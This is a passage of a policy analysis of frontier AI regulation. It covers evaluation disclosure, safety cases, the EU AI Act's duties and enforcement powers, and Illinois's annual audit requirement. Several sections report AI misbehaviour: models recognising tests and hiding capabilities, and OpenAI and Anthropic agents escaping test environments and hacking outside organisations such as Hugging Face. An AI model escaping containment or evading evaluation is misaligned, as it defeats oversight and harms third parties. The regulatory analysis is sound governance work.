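| Disclose failed runs, changes to the test and signs that the model recognized it | Yes | Full logs compared with the published report |
| Meet a limit on one narrow result, such as the share of a fixed set of dangerous requests that a filter blocks | Only where the test is reliable, and with regular revision | The score |
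| Stay below a set probability of catastrophe | No | Nothing that experts agree on |

The summaries that the state laws require don't have to describe the method, so a company can report that a model "did not reach" a threshold without stating how many trials it ran. With that number, a reader could work out the upper bound in a few seconds.

Keeping test questions secret makes an evaluation somewhat harder for others to repeat. A law could require the company to publish its method and share the questions only with an outside checker.

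These requirements would not make a weak test strong, but they would let other experts see when a test was badly chosen, which they often can't do now.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this kind of disclosure has to come before standards. In Cotra's view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring the risk. More public evidence would let companies copy each other's methods, let outside scientists join the argument, and expose evaluators who do poor work.

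### The case for a rough threshold

There is a decent case for setting a numerical limit even without a perfect test. The laws already use rough thresholds, such as 10^26 operations in training, to tell companies which rules apply to them, though nobody thinks that a model just above that line is dangerous and one just below it is safe. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times longer in a year, and a legislature that waits for a perfect test may still have no limit by then.

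The hypothetical Company A set its own threshold at 50 workable plans out of 100 and released a model that produced 30. A statutory limit of 20 might be somewhat arbitrary, but it would have stopped that release.

A pass mark risks being treated as a certificate of safety. A company whose model scored 19 could advertise it as officially safe, even if the test measured the wrong capability or the model had recognized that it was being tested. Developers would also have a strong reason to train for the test, and the better they did so, the less informative the score would be.

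It is therefore safer to use a rough number to trigger closer examination than to permit release. Triggering an examination too early means some weeks of extra testing for the developer, while certifying a dangerous model could lead to deaths. A trigger can also work with uncertain evidence, because the law could treat a threshold as crossed unless the developer shows that it has not been. That rule would have resolved the disagreement about Anthropic's July models in favor of more scrutiny.

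### Safety cases

A closer examination could review a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests, records or reasoning. A reviewer then looks for the weakest part of the argument.

Other dangerous industries use safety cases. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore platforms to submit them. An operator can't run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

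Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same structure. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company has considered the right threats. It also lists ways it could be wrong, one of which is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

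A safety case is more flexible than a pass mark because the developer can replace a test that has become too easy without waiting for a new law. It can also combine evidence from several sources, none of them conclusive. Anthropic uses four separate arguments to support its claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. Two of them, taken alone, support only "somewhat unlikely".

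Combining evidence this way is reasonable if the arguments are independent. If four checks would each miss a misaligned model 30% of the time, and they fail independently, all four would miss it 0.8% of the time. But if one weakness, such as the model recognizing tests, makes all four fail together, the figure could stay close to 30%. A reviewer therefore has to find out how independent the checks are.

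A safety case can also become a formality. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, and an official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. AI developers face a similar temptation to assume that a new model is safe because earlier models have caused no catastrophe.

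A reviewer can reject a safety case only if it makes a claim that could be false. "The risk is low" doesn't qualify unless the developer explains what "low" means and what evidence would change its mind. The reviewer also needs the underlying evidence, because the developer's summary may hide problems. METR (2025) had to ask for more unpublished evidence when it reviewed an early Anthropic report on sabotage risk, and it received some of that evidence in conversation. In the October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had withheld from the public version.

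Other experts can't check a reviewer's verdict if the evidence stays secret. METR's November assessment found that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for this finding as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so most outsiders can't judge whether it is convincing.

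Finally, the law must settle who has to prove what. METR (2026) faced this question in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

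METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic would have met a rule requiring the model to be safe, but not one requiring the developer to show that it is safe. The choice of rule had no practical effect here, because Anthropic had already released the model and METR had no power to withdraw it.

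## The European Union's duties and the regulator that assesses them

The European Commission, unlike METR, can have a model withdrawn from the EU market.

The EU AI Act puts duties on the "providers" of general-purpose models, meaning the companies that develop them and offer them in the EU. It gives the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, the authority to supervise these companies. The Act describes the main safety duties in a few lines, and a voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail. Under the code, the developer still chooses how much risk is acceptable, but it has to justify that choice to the AI Office, which has access to the evidence.

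### Which models and which risks

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Article 51, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is simpler than passing a new law.

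Article 51 has no revenue test, so a small company with a very capable model would have the same basic duties as Google. EU law also covers a broader range of risks than the US state laws. These include serious effects on public health, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths, so a chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time might well count.

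The European Commission says developers must notify it when they know they are developing such a model. Developers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, although the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. For models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, the Commission says the duties start on August 2, 2027.

### Four duties and no stated level of risk

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to:

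- evaluate the model using standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattacks

The duty to mitigate goes further than state laws such as California's, which requires a large developer to follow its own framework. A developer in the EU must reduce the risk whatever its framework contains, but the Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain or what makes cybersecurity "adequate".

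In the long term, the Act relies on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity" for the duties it covers, so the Commission would have to show that the developer had broken the law anyway.

No harmonised standard for these duties seems to exist yet. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models mentions only the code of practice and "alternative adequate means" as ways to show compliance. Standards for the Act's high-risk AI systems have also been slow to arrive. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a Commission proposal to delay the rules for those systems to as late as December 2027, depending partly on whether standards were ready.

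Until a standard appears, developers can rely on the code, which offers weaker protection. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Breaking the code doesn't seem to be an offense in itself, because the Commission can fine a developer only for breaching the Act or refusing the Commission's requests. California is stricter in this respect, because its law makes a large developer's framework binding.

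### Companies that do not sign

Most of the relevant developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have signed the code. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company can withdraw its signature at any time.

A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties under the Act but must find another way to show that it meets them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, such a company has to report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The FAQ suggests a "gap analysis", in which the company compares its measures with those in the code. The company may also get more requests for information and for access to its models.

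The code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that reject it. A developer could use a different method, but would probably have to explain why it works at least as well as the code's.

### One risk under the code

The hypothetical Company A set its threshold at 50 workable virus plans from 100 volunteers, then released a model that produced 30 without adding a filter. Under the code, it would have to take that risk through these steps:

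| Step | What the code requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Consider four specified risks, plus any others that a structured search finds | Which other risks to add |
| Describe how harm could happen | Write scenarios for each risk | How many, and in how much detail |
| Test the model | Use rigorous, reproducible tests that draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could | Which tests to run and how to score them |
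| Estimate the risk | Estimate both the probability and the severity of harm | Whether to use numbers or words such as "moderate" |
| Set acceptance criteria | Define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached | Where each tier lies |
| Allow for error | Add an "appropriate" safety margin | How wide to make it |
| Decide | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Whether it is acceptable |

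The four specified risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A company can't skip one of these on the grounds that the research is immature, as Cohere did with several risks in its framework.

The requirement that tiers be measurable also rules out some of the vague thresholds in company frameworks. Amazon's threshold of "material uplift" would be hard to call measurable without a figure. Company A's threshold of 50 plans is measurable, and its model has not reached it, so the company would formally comply.

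Company A would still have to justify the figure, including a margin for weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If it decided the risk was unacceptable, it could not release the model until it had added safeguards and repeated the whole assessment. But the code sets no maximum number of workable plans, and Company A itself decides whether the risk is acceptable.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the tiers make companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. That is an improvement, but a company can still change its framework, provided it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. xAI could have dropped its cybersecurity thresholds under this rule, though the AI Office could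 have compared the two versions and asked about the test results.

Many of the code's requirements refer to the "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond ordinary best practice. The requirements can therefore become stricter as methods improve, without anyone rewriting them. But what counts as state of the art is open to dispute, because the code has no official list of tests that qualify.

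### What the AI Office receives

A developer must give the AI Office its full framework and, by the time it releases a model, a Model Report. The only redactions allowed in the report are those that national security law requires, so trade secrets stay in. The report must include:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
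- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with the methods and scoring
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks
- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards
- any available reports from outside evaluators

The AI Office receives something close to a safety case, which is far more than a US state receives. An expert there could use the random samples to check whether the volunteers' "unworkable" plans really were unworkable.

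The developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has an interim version containing the justification. A model could therefore be in use for three weeks before the regulator sees the test results. A developer must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

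The public may see less than it does in California, because developers must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information.

### Outside evaluators

The code requires both the developer's own staff and independent outside evaluators to test a model before release. None of the three US states requires outside evaluators to do this.

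A developer can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

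Evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or be under its control. They need enough access, information, computing power and time. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Where appropriate, access includes the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, so evaluators can measure what the model could do if an attacker got past its filters.

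After release, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for further research. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

However, the developer chooses the evaluators who test the model before release, and it could still release the model if they reported that it was dangerous. The AI Office would normally have their report, and the developer has to tell the Office why it chose those evaluators and whether their findings influenced its release decision.

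### Fixed measures for security and incidents

The code is more specific about security than about acceptable risk. Developers must defend unreleased models against attackers including a criminal group with roughly the skills of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The state laws let developers choose which attackers to prepare for. The code also lists measures such as 256-bit encryption of stored model weights, though developers can substitute others that achieve the same goal.

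Incident reports have fixed deadlines too. A developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. A single death requires a report, even if it is unrelated to a catastrophic risk.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

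The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance.

If that is not enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A separate Commission regulation governs these evaluations and the procedure for fines. According to the law firm CMS, a draft of that regulation also covered access to model weights and the computers that host the model.

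Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine.

Article 93 lets the Commission request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, but omits the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern". The only express condition on the power to restrict or withdraw a model is that doing so be "necessary and appropriate".

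The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with more than €500 million in turnover. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. If a two-week delay for safety tests would cost that developer $20 million, even a one-in-ten chance of the full EU fine should persuade it to wait.

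The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the developer's side before imposing the fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

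### The first inquiries

The first test came in summer 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic models got out of test environments and hacked other organizations. Officials said on July 31 that both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, criticised the Commission's restraint, calling Europe's response to the first such intrusion "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A Commission official told the same publication that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

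In October, after consulting its scientific panel, the AI Office sent Anthropic and OpenAI questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called the inquiry an investigation.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4, citing anonymous sources, that the European Commission planned to start proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

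Bloomberg also noted that formal proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

### Does the research exemption cover an escaped model?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing.

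A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Act would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. This is sensible policy but fits the Act's text poorly, because a model reaches the market when a company supplies it for distribution or use as part of its business. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face rather than being supplied to it.

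The Commission might do better to argue that the exemption in Article 2(8) had already ended. The exemption would not cover a company's testing of a model that it had already released in the EU. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, argues that the exemption also ends when a company starts using a model internally.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this some support. It treats a model with systemic risk as on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, even if only for internal use. But the Act's definition of putting a system into service for a company's own use refers to use "in the Union", so a system a company uses only in California might not qualify.

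The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions". This phrase seems to describe trials that a developer plans to run in the real world. These developers thought their models were contained, so the exclusion may not apply to their tests, even though an agent that attacks a live website is acting in the real world.

Bloomberg's sources suggested a different argument, that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this because it covers risks that may stem from a model's "development". The companies could reply that Article 2(8) excludes this work from the Act, and that Article 55 only requires them to consider those risks once they release the model. The Commission's reading is better for safety because a model can do harm before a company releases it. The wording doesn't clearly settle the question, so a court may have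 to decide.

If the companies are right, the EU would have less oversight of unreleased models than California, which at least requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use.

### Who has the last word

The EU has a regulator with a right to see the evidence of compliance, and a breach carries consequences large enough to matter to a big company. These two parts of an enforceable duty are weak or missing in the US states. The EU's duty to mitigate risk is also broader than a duty to follow a plan.

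The EU sets only part of the evaluation criterion. It specifies four risks, sets demanding standards for the tests and requires measurable tiers, but the developer chooses the threshold for each tier. If Company A released its model in the EU with a threshold of 50 workable plans, no rule would make that threshold unlawful.

The difference is that the AI Office could read the justification, ask for all the plans, have its own experts repeat the trial and conclude that Company A had not mitigated the risk. The Commission could then request a filter or have the model withdrawn.

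Company A would learn the regulator's view only after releasing the model, and could reasonably complain that nobody had told it the limit in advance. The Commission could reduce that uncertainty without a new law by publishing guidance on which tier it considers acceptable for each of the four risks, or by encouraging developers to add such tiers when it next reviews the code, which it must do at least every two years. If the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could also write common rules under the part of Article 56 that Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

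## The annual audit that Illinois requires

Illinois has no office that can examine a developer's evidence itself, as the EU's AI Office can, so from 2028 the state will rely on private auditors whom the developers choose and pay. An auditor will check whether a developer followed its own framework and met the other requirements in the same section of the law. The state is entitled only to a redacted version of the auditor's report.

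### From hiring to signature

Section 10(d) of the Illinois Act requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A frontier developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and would need an auditor from April 2029.

The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit and doesn't define the period that an audit covers. The framework duty also starts on January 1, 2028, so an auditor who began work that month would have almost no conduct to examine. The first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

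The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions make sense for a list of a model's security weaknesses, but an auditor who can't keep notes would find it hard to defend the report later. Legislators seem to have expected auditors to keep some papers, because the Act exempts their notes and work papers from public records requests if the state obtains them.

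The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and any recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the audit's methodology and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest they had, and how the auditor managed such conflicts

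The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. The civil penalties in Section 25 apply only to developers, so an auditor who signed a careless report would face no fine under the Act.

### What reaches the state

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Either office can ask for access to the report, but Section 10(d) gives the state no right to the full report, because the developer may still redact it for reasons such as trade secrets and cybersecurity.

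Summaries of the law differ on which version of the audit report goes to the state. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) wrongly says that the state receives full reports. The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) correctly says that it receives a redacted one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions a copy "upon request" but leaves out the one that developers must send automatically. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) is ambiguous, because it refers to a redacted version for the public and "the audit report" for the state.

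An earlier draft would have given the state much more access. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, would have let the two offices see the report on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. A second amendment replaced that wording with the version that became law.

The state might still get a full report if a developer volunteered it or the attorney general obtained it in a lawsuit. The Act exempts such copies from public records requests.

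Without the full report, officials can't judge whether the developer redacted too much. If an auditor wrote that a company had skipped its virology test to meet a release date, the company would struggle to call that a trade secret. It could more plausibly justify removing an auditor's explanation of why a test was weak.

### What the auditor checks

The audit covers only Section 10 of the Act, although Cooley describes it as covering compliance with the whole Act. Section 10 contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of risk from internal use, along with the ban on false statements. Incident reports, ownership disclosures and whistleblower protections are in other sections. A developer could therefore miss the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident and still get a clean audit report, unless its framework had also promised prompt reporting. A federal standard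 can replace the Illinois law only if it requires audits of incident reporting, even though the state's own audit leaves that out.

The second amendment changed the audit in several ways:

| | Draft of May 11 | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| How to conduct the audit | "Best practices" | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Auditor's qualifications | None stated | Demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety |
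| Main finding | The steps the developer took to comply | Whether the developer substantially complied |
| Failures to report | Any instance of noncompliance that the auditor identified | Material deviations |
| Description of the audit's methodology | Not required | Required |

The Act has stricter rules than the draft on who can do the audit, but a looser standard for compliance. An auditor can now overlook a trivial lapse, such as a framework update published two days late. But the Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material". If a developer ran nine of the ten tests it had promised, one auditor might call that substantial compliance and another might not, especially if the missing test was the one for biological weapons.

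Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow the rules. The auditor must assess them in detail, including whether the company has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority. This could be the most useful part of the report, because governance is where SaferAI found the largest gap between typical frameworks and the best practices in use.

The ban on false statements could also require the auditor to check more than paperwork. To judge whether a developer complied, the auditor would have to compare the developer's public claims about risk with its internal test results.

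The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good. The hypothetical Company A, whose threshold of 50 virus plans let it release its model without a filter, would get a clean report. Company C, which added a filter but skipped the outside test it had promised, would probably get a report of a material deviation. A customer who relied on the two reports would choose Company A's model, even though it is more dangerous.

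*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls the audit "relatively modest" for this reason, but defends it because experts still dispute how to measure safety. Such an audit can still resolve some disputes. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework in February 2026, outsiders could not see which safeguards the company had used. An auditor could have checked which ones it used, but could not have determined what the framework's ambiguous wording required.

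### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

To an American accountant, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. They don't cover a company's promises about virology tests. Accountants check promises of that kind under separate rules, called attestation standards in the United States and assurance standards internationally.

One such standard is *AT Section 101*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which applies when an accountant reports on a subject that is another party's responsibility. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has its own series, and O'Reilly's *AT-C Preface* lists a section on compliance attestation in it. The core of that series builds on an international standard, according to the Journal of Accountancy. That standard is *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews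 of Historical Financial Information*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

The Illinois Act doesn't specify any of these. A court would probably read its phrase broadly enough to include them, because rules for financial statements would be of little use in this audit.

The Act requires an audit of compliance, and standards for auditing compliance exist. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST*, a letter to the governor, Amy Bos (2026) of NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued that the required standards don't exist. Bos wrote that there are no generally accepted auditing standards "for frontier model safety", which is true, but a compliance audit doesn't need those standards.

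In an attestation, an auditor compares a subject with criteria, using evidence, and gives a written conclusion for people outside the company. Here the subject is the developer's conduct over a period, and the criteria are Section 10 and the developer's framework. The evidence can include test records and interviews.

Under the AICPA's rules, a company must claim that it complied with the law before an accountant can examine its compliance. The Journal of Accountancy explains that accountants can't use the alternative, measuring the subject directly, for compliance work. Requiring a claim first would help in Illinois, because a developer would have to commit to a specific claim before the auditor tested it.

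These rules are written for accountants. The IAASB lets other competent professionals use its standard, but only if they meet ethics and quality control requirements as demanding as those for accountants. A small AI testing laboratory might need to create most of the necessary procedures from scratch.

### How much assurance

Accountants offer different levels of checking, and the Act doesn't specify which one it requires.

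| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Agreed-upon procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Enough to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low | Less work, with a higher risk of a wrong conclusion | Only the checks that the parties agreed on |
| Typical result | "In our opinion, the company complied in all material respects" | "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that it did not comply" | "We read 25 release records, and 24 contained a test result" |
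| Conclusion about compliance | Yes | Yes, but weaker | No |

Under the IAASB's standard, limited assurance only has to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Agreed-upon procedures don't count as assurance, because they leave the reader to draw the conclusion. Such procedures would not satisfy the Illinois Act, which requires the auditor to report whether the developer substantially complied.

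The Illinois law doesn't rule out limited assurance. But the AICPA has long barred accountants from giving limited assurance on legal compliance, so a US accounting firm would probably have to provide reasonable assurance. A firm outside the accounting profession might provide less assurance and still call its work an audit.

Even reasonable assurance leaves room for error, because auditors usually check only a sample. Suppose a developer released 200 model updates in a year and promised a safety test for each, and the auditor picked 25 at random. If 21 of the 200 tests never happened, the auditor would have about a 5% chance of missing all of them. A larger sample would reduce that risk, but the Act sets no minimum.

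### Which promises an auditor can test

An accountant can't accept this kind of work without suitable criteria. The PCAOB's standard requires criteria to be:

- relevant to the subject
- objective, meaning free from bias
- measurable, so that different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results
- complete, so that they omit nothing that would change the conclusion

The international list is similar, but has reliability, neutrality and understandability in place of objectivity and measurability. Ciferi's *What are criteria (in assurance)?*, a guide for auditors, adds that established criteria are presumed suitable, while criteria that a company develops for itself are not. The Illinois audit uses both kinds. A deadline in the statute is an established criterion, but the developer sets the thresholds in its own framework, so the auditor must consider whether they are suitable.

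Some typical clauses would pass this test more easily than others:

| Clause in a framework | Could an auditor test it? |
|---|---|
| "We run the virology trial before every release and give the results to the release committee" | Yes, from dated records |
| "We add a filter if more than 20 of 100 volunteers produce a workable plan" | Yes, if the framework also fixes how to run the trial and mark the plans |
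| "The chief risk officer can stop a release" | Partly. The auditor can confirm the formal power, but may find no case in which anyone used it |
| "We apply safeguards proportionate to the risk" | No, unless the company defines "proportionate" |
| "We may consult outside experts" | No, because the company could never break this promise |

NYU Stern found clauses like the last one in several companies' published frameworks.

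Whether a criterion is suitable also depends on what the auditor is checking. Company A's threshold of 50 plans is a good criterion for checking whether the company followed its framework, but a poor one for checking whether the model is safe, because it leaves out the evidence that far fewer plans might already be too many. An auditor can therefore use the threshold as long as the report doesn't imply that the model is safe.

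Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 601*, an accountant who reports on a company's internal control over compliance also needs suitable criteria for evaluating it, and the Illinois Act supplies none. Auditors could borrow a general internal control framework from corporate accounting, but it wouldn't cover how much authority an AI company's safety staff should have.

An auditor who finds a clause too vague can ask the developer for the working definition its staff use and test the company against that, or report that the clause was untestable. In a serious case, the IAASB requires an auditor who can't obtain enough assurance to either decline to give a conclusion or withdraw. A developer without a completed audit could face a fine, which gives it some reason to write clearly. But an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to accept whatever definition the company offers.

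### The dispute in the legislature

When senators first debated the audit on May 13, the draft set no qualifications for auditors. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor" from doing the job (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances as Advocates Say It's Only the First Step*). The bill's second amendment added the requirement that auditors be competent, after recommendations and requests from Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation.

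TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, still objected. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on May 20 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that lawmakers had researched the market and found small specialist firms and large international accounting firms that could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

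Linero and Didech were partly answering different questions. Didech was probably right that capable firms exist, at least if they combine their expertise. James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company, argue in a Chicago Tribune opinion article republished by The Korea Times that accounting firms know how to check an organization against a written set of controls, while specialist laboratories understand the models. The Act accepts experience in "contracting with" technical experts, so an accounting firm could bring in people from a laboratory.

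Some of the promises auditors must check will be too vague to test. This is a bigger difficulty than having to decide what counts as substantial compliance. Linero was right that auditors would have to use their own judgment about that, and hiring better experts won't make "substantially" more precise, but auditors in other fields also judge what is material.

Trade associations wanted Illinois to wait. The Computer and Communications Industry Association's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) recommended a feasibility study like one Virginia has ordered. Virginia's study will examine whether "measurable and objective metrics" exist for AI risk and whether the state should license the organizations that assess it. Those questions are worth settling before requiring anyone to certify that a model is safe, but they matter less for an audit of whether a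 company kept its promises.

NYU Stern considered the trade groups' objection weak, partly because the 2028 start date gives auditors time to prepare. The Malackowskis argue that the auditing profession can grow to meet the need, as it did when the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 expanded independent auditing of companies' accounts. But those laws also created a federal regulator with power over accounting rules, and Illinois has given no agency comparable power over AI audits.

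Six leading companies, including Google and Meta, have agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Bos's earlier claim that the requirement was "impossible" now looks less convincing.

Some opponents also objected to the cost for startups, although companies with $500 million or less in annual revenue don't need an audit. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. His better argument was that the audit broke with the plan for all three states to follow the same framework.

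Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez praising its "enforceable accountability" and OpenAI calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". Both companies can easily afford an audit, and they will write the frameworks their auditors apply. OpenAI also wanted the states to converge on a national standard. Their support is still worth something, because an audit creates legal risk for them. Cooley warns developers that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between what a company promised and what it did.

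The House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU has several years' experience with a similar requirement. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create for society, take measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit every year. The DSA requires the measures to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", so an auditor has to consider whether the measures are good enough, as well as whether the platform did what it promised.

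Those words are as hard to measure as anything in an AI framework. Before the first reports were due, the European Commission adopted detailed rules on audit methods, which require reasonable assurance and require platforms to give auditors the benchmarks that the platforms use to monitor their own compliance. In the first reports, most of which came out in late 2024, auditors often adopted the platform's own definitions when terms were undefined. Some also declined to reach conclusions about duties that the Commission was already investigating.

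The auditors still gave several large platforms a negative overall opinion, because failing a single duty could be enough even if a platform had met most of the others. Some of these platforms might have passed under Illinois's test of substantial compliance.

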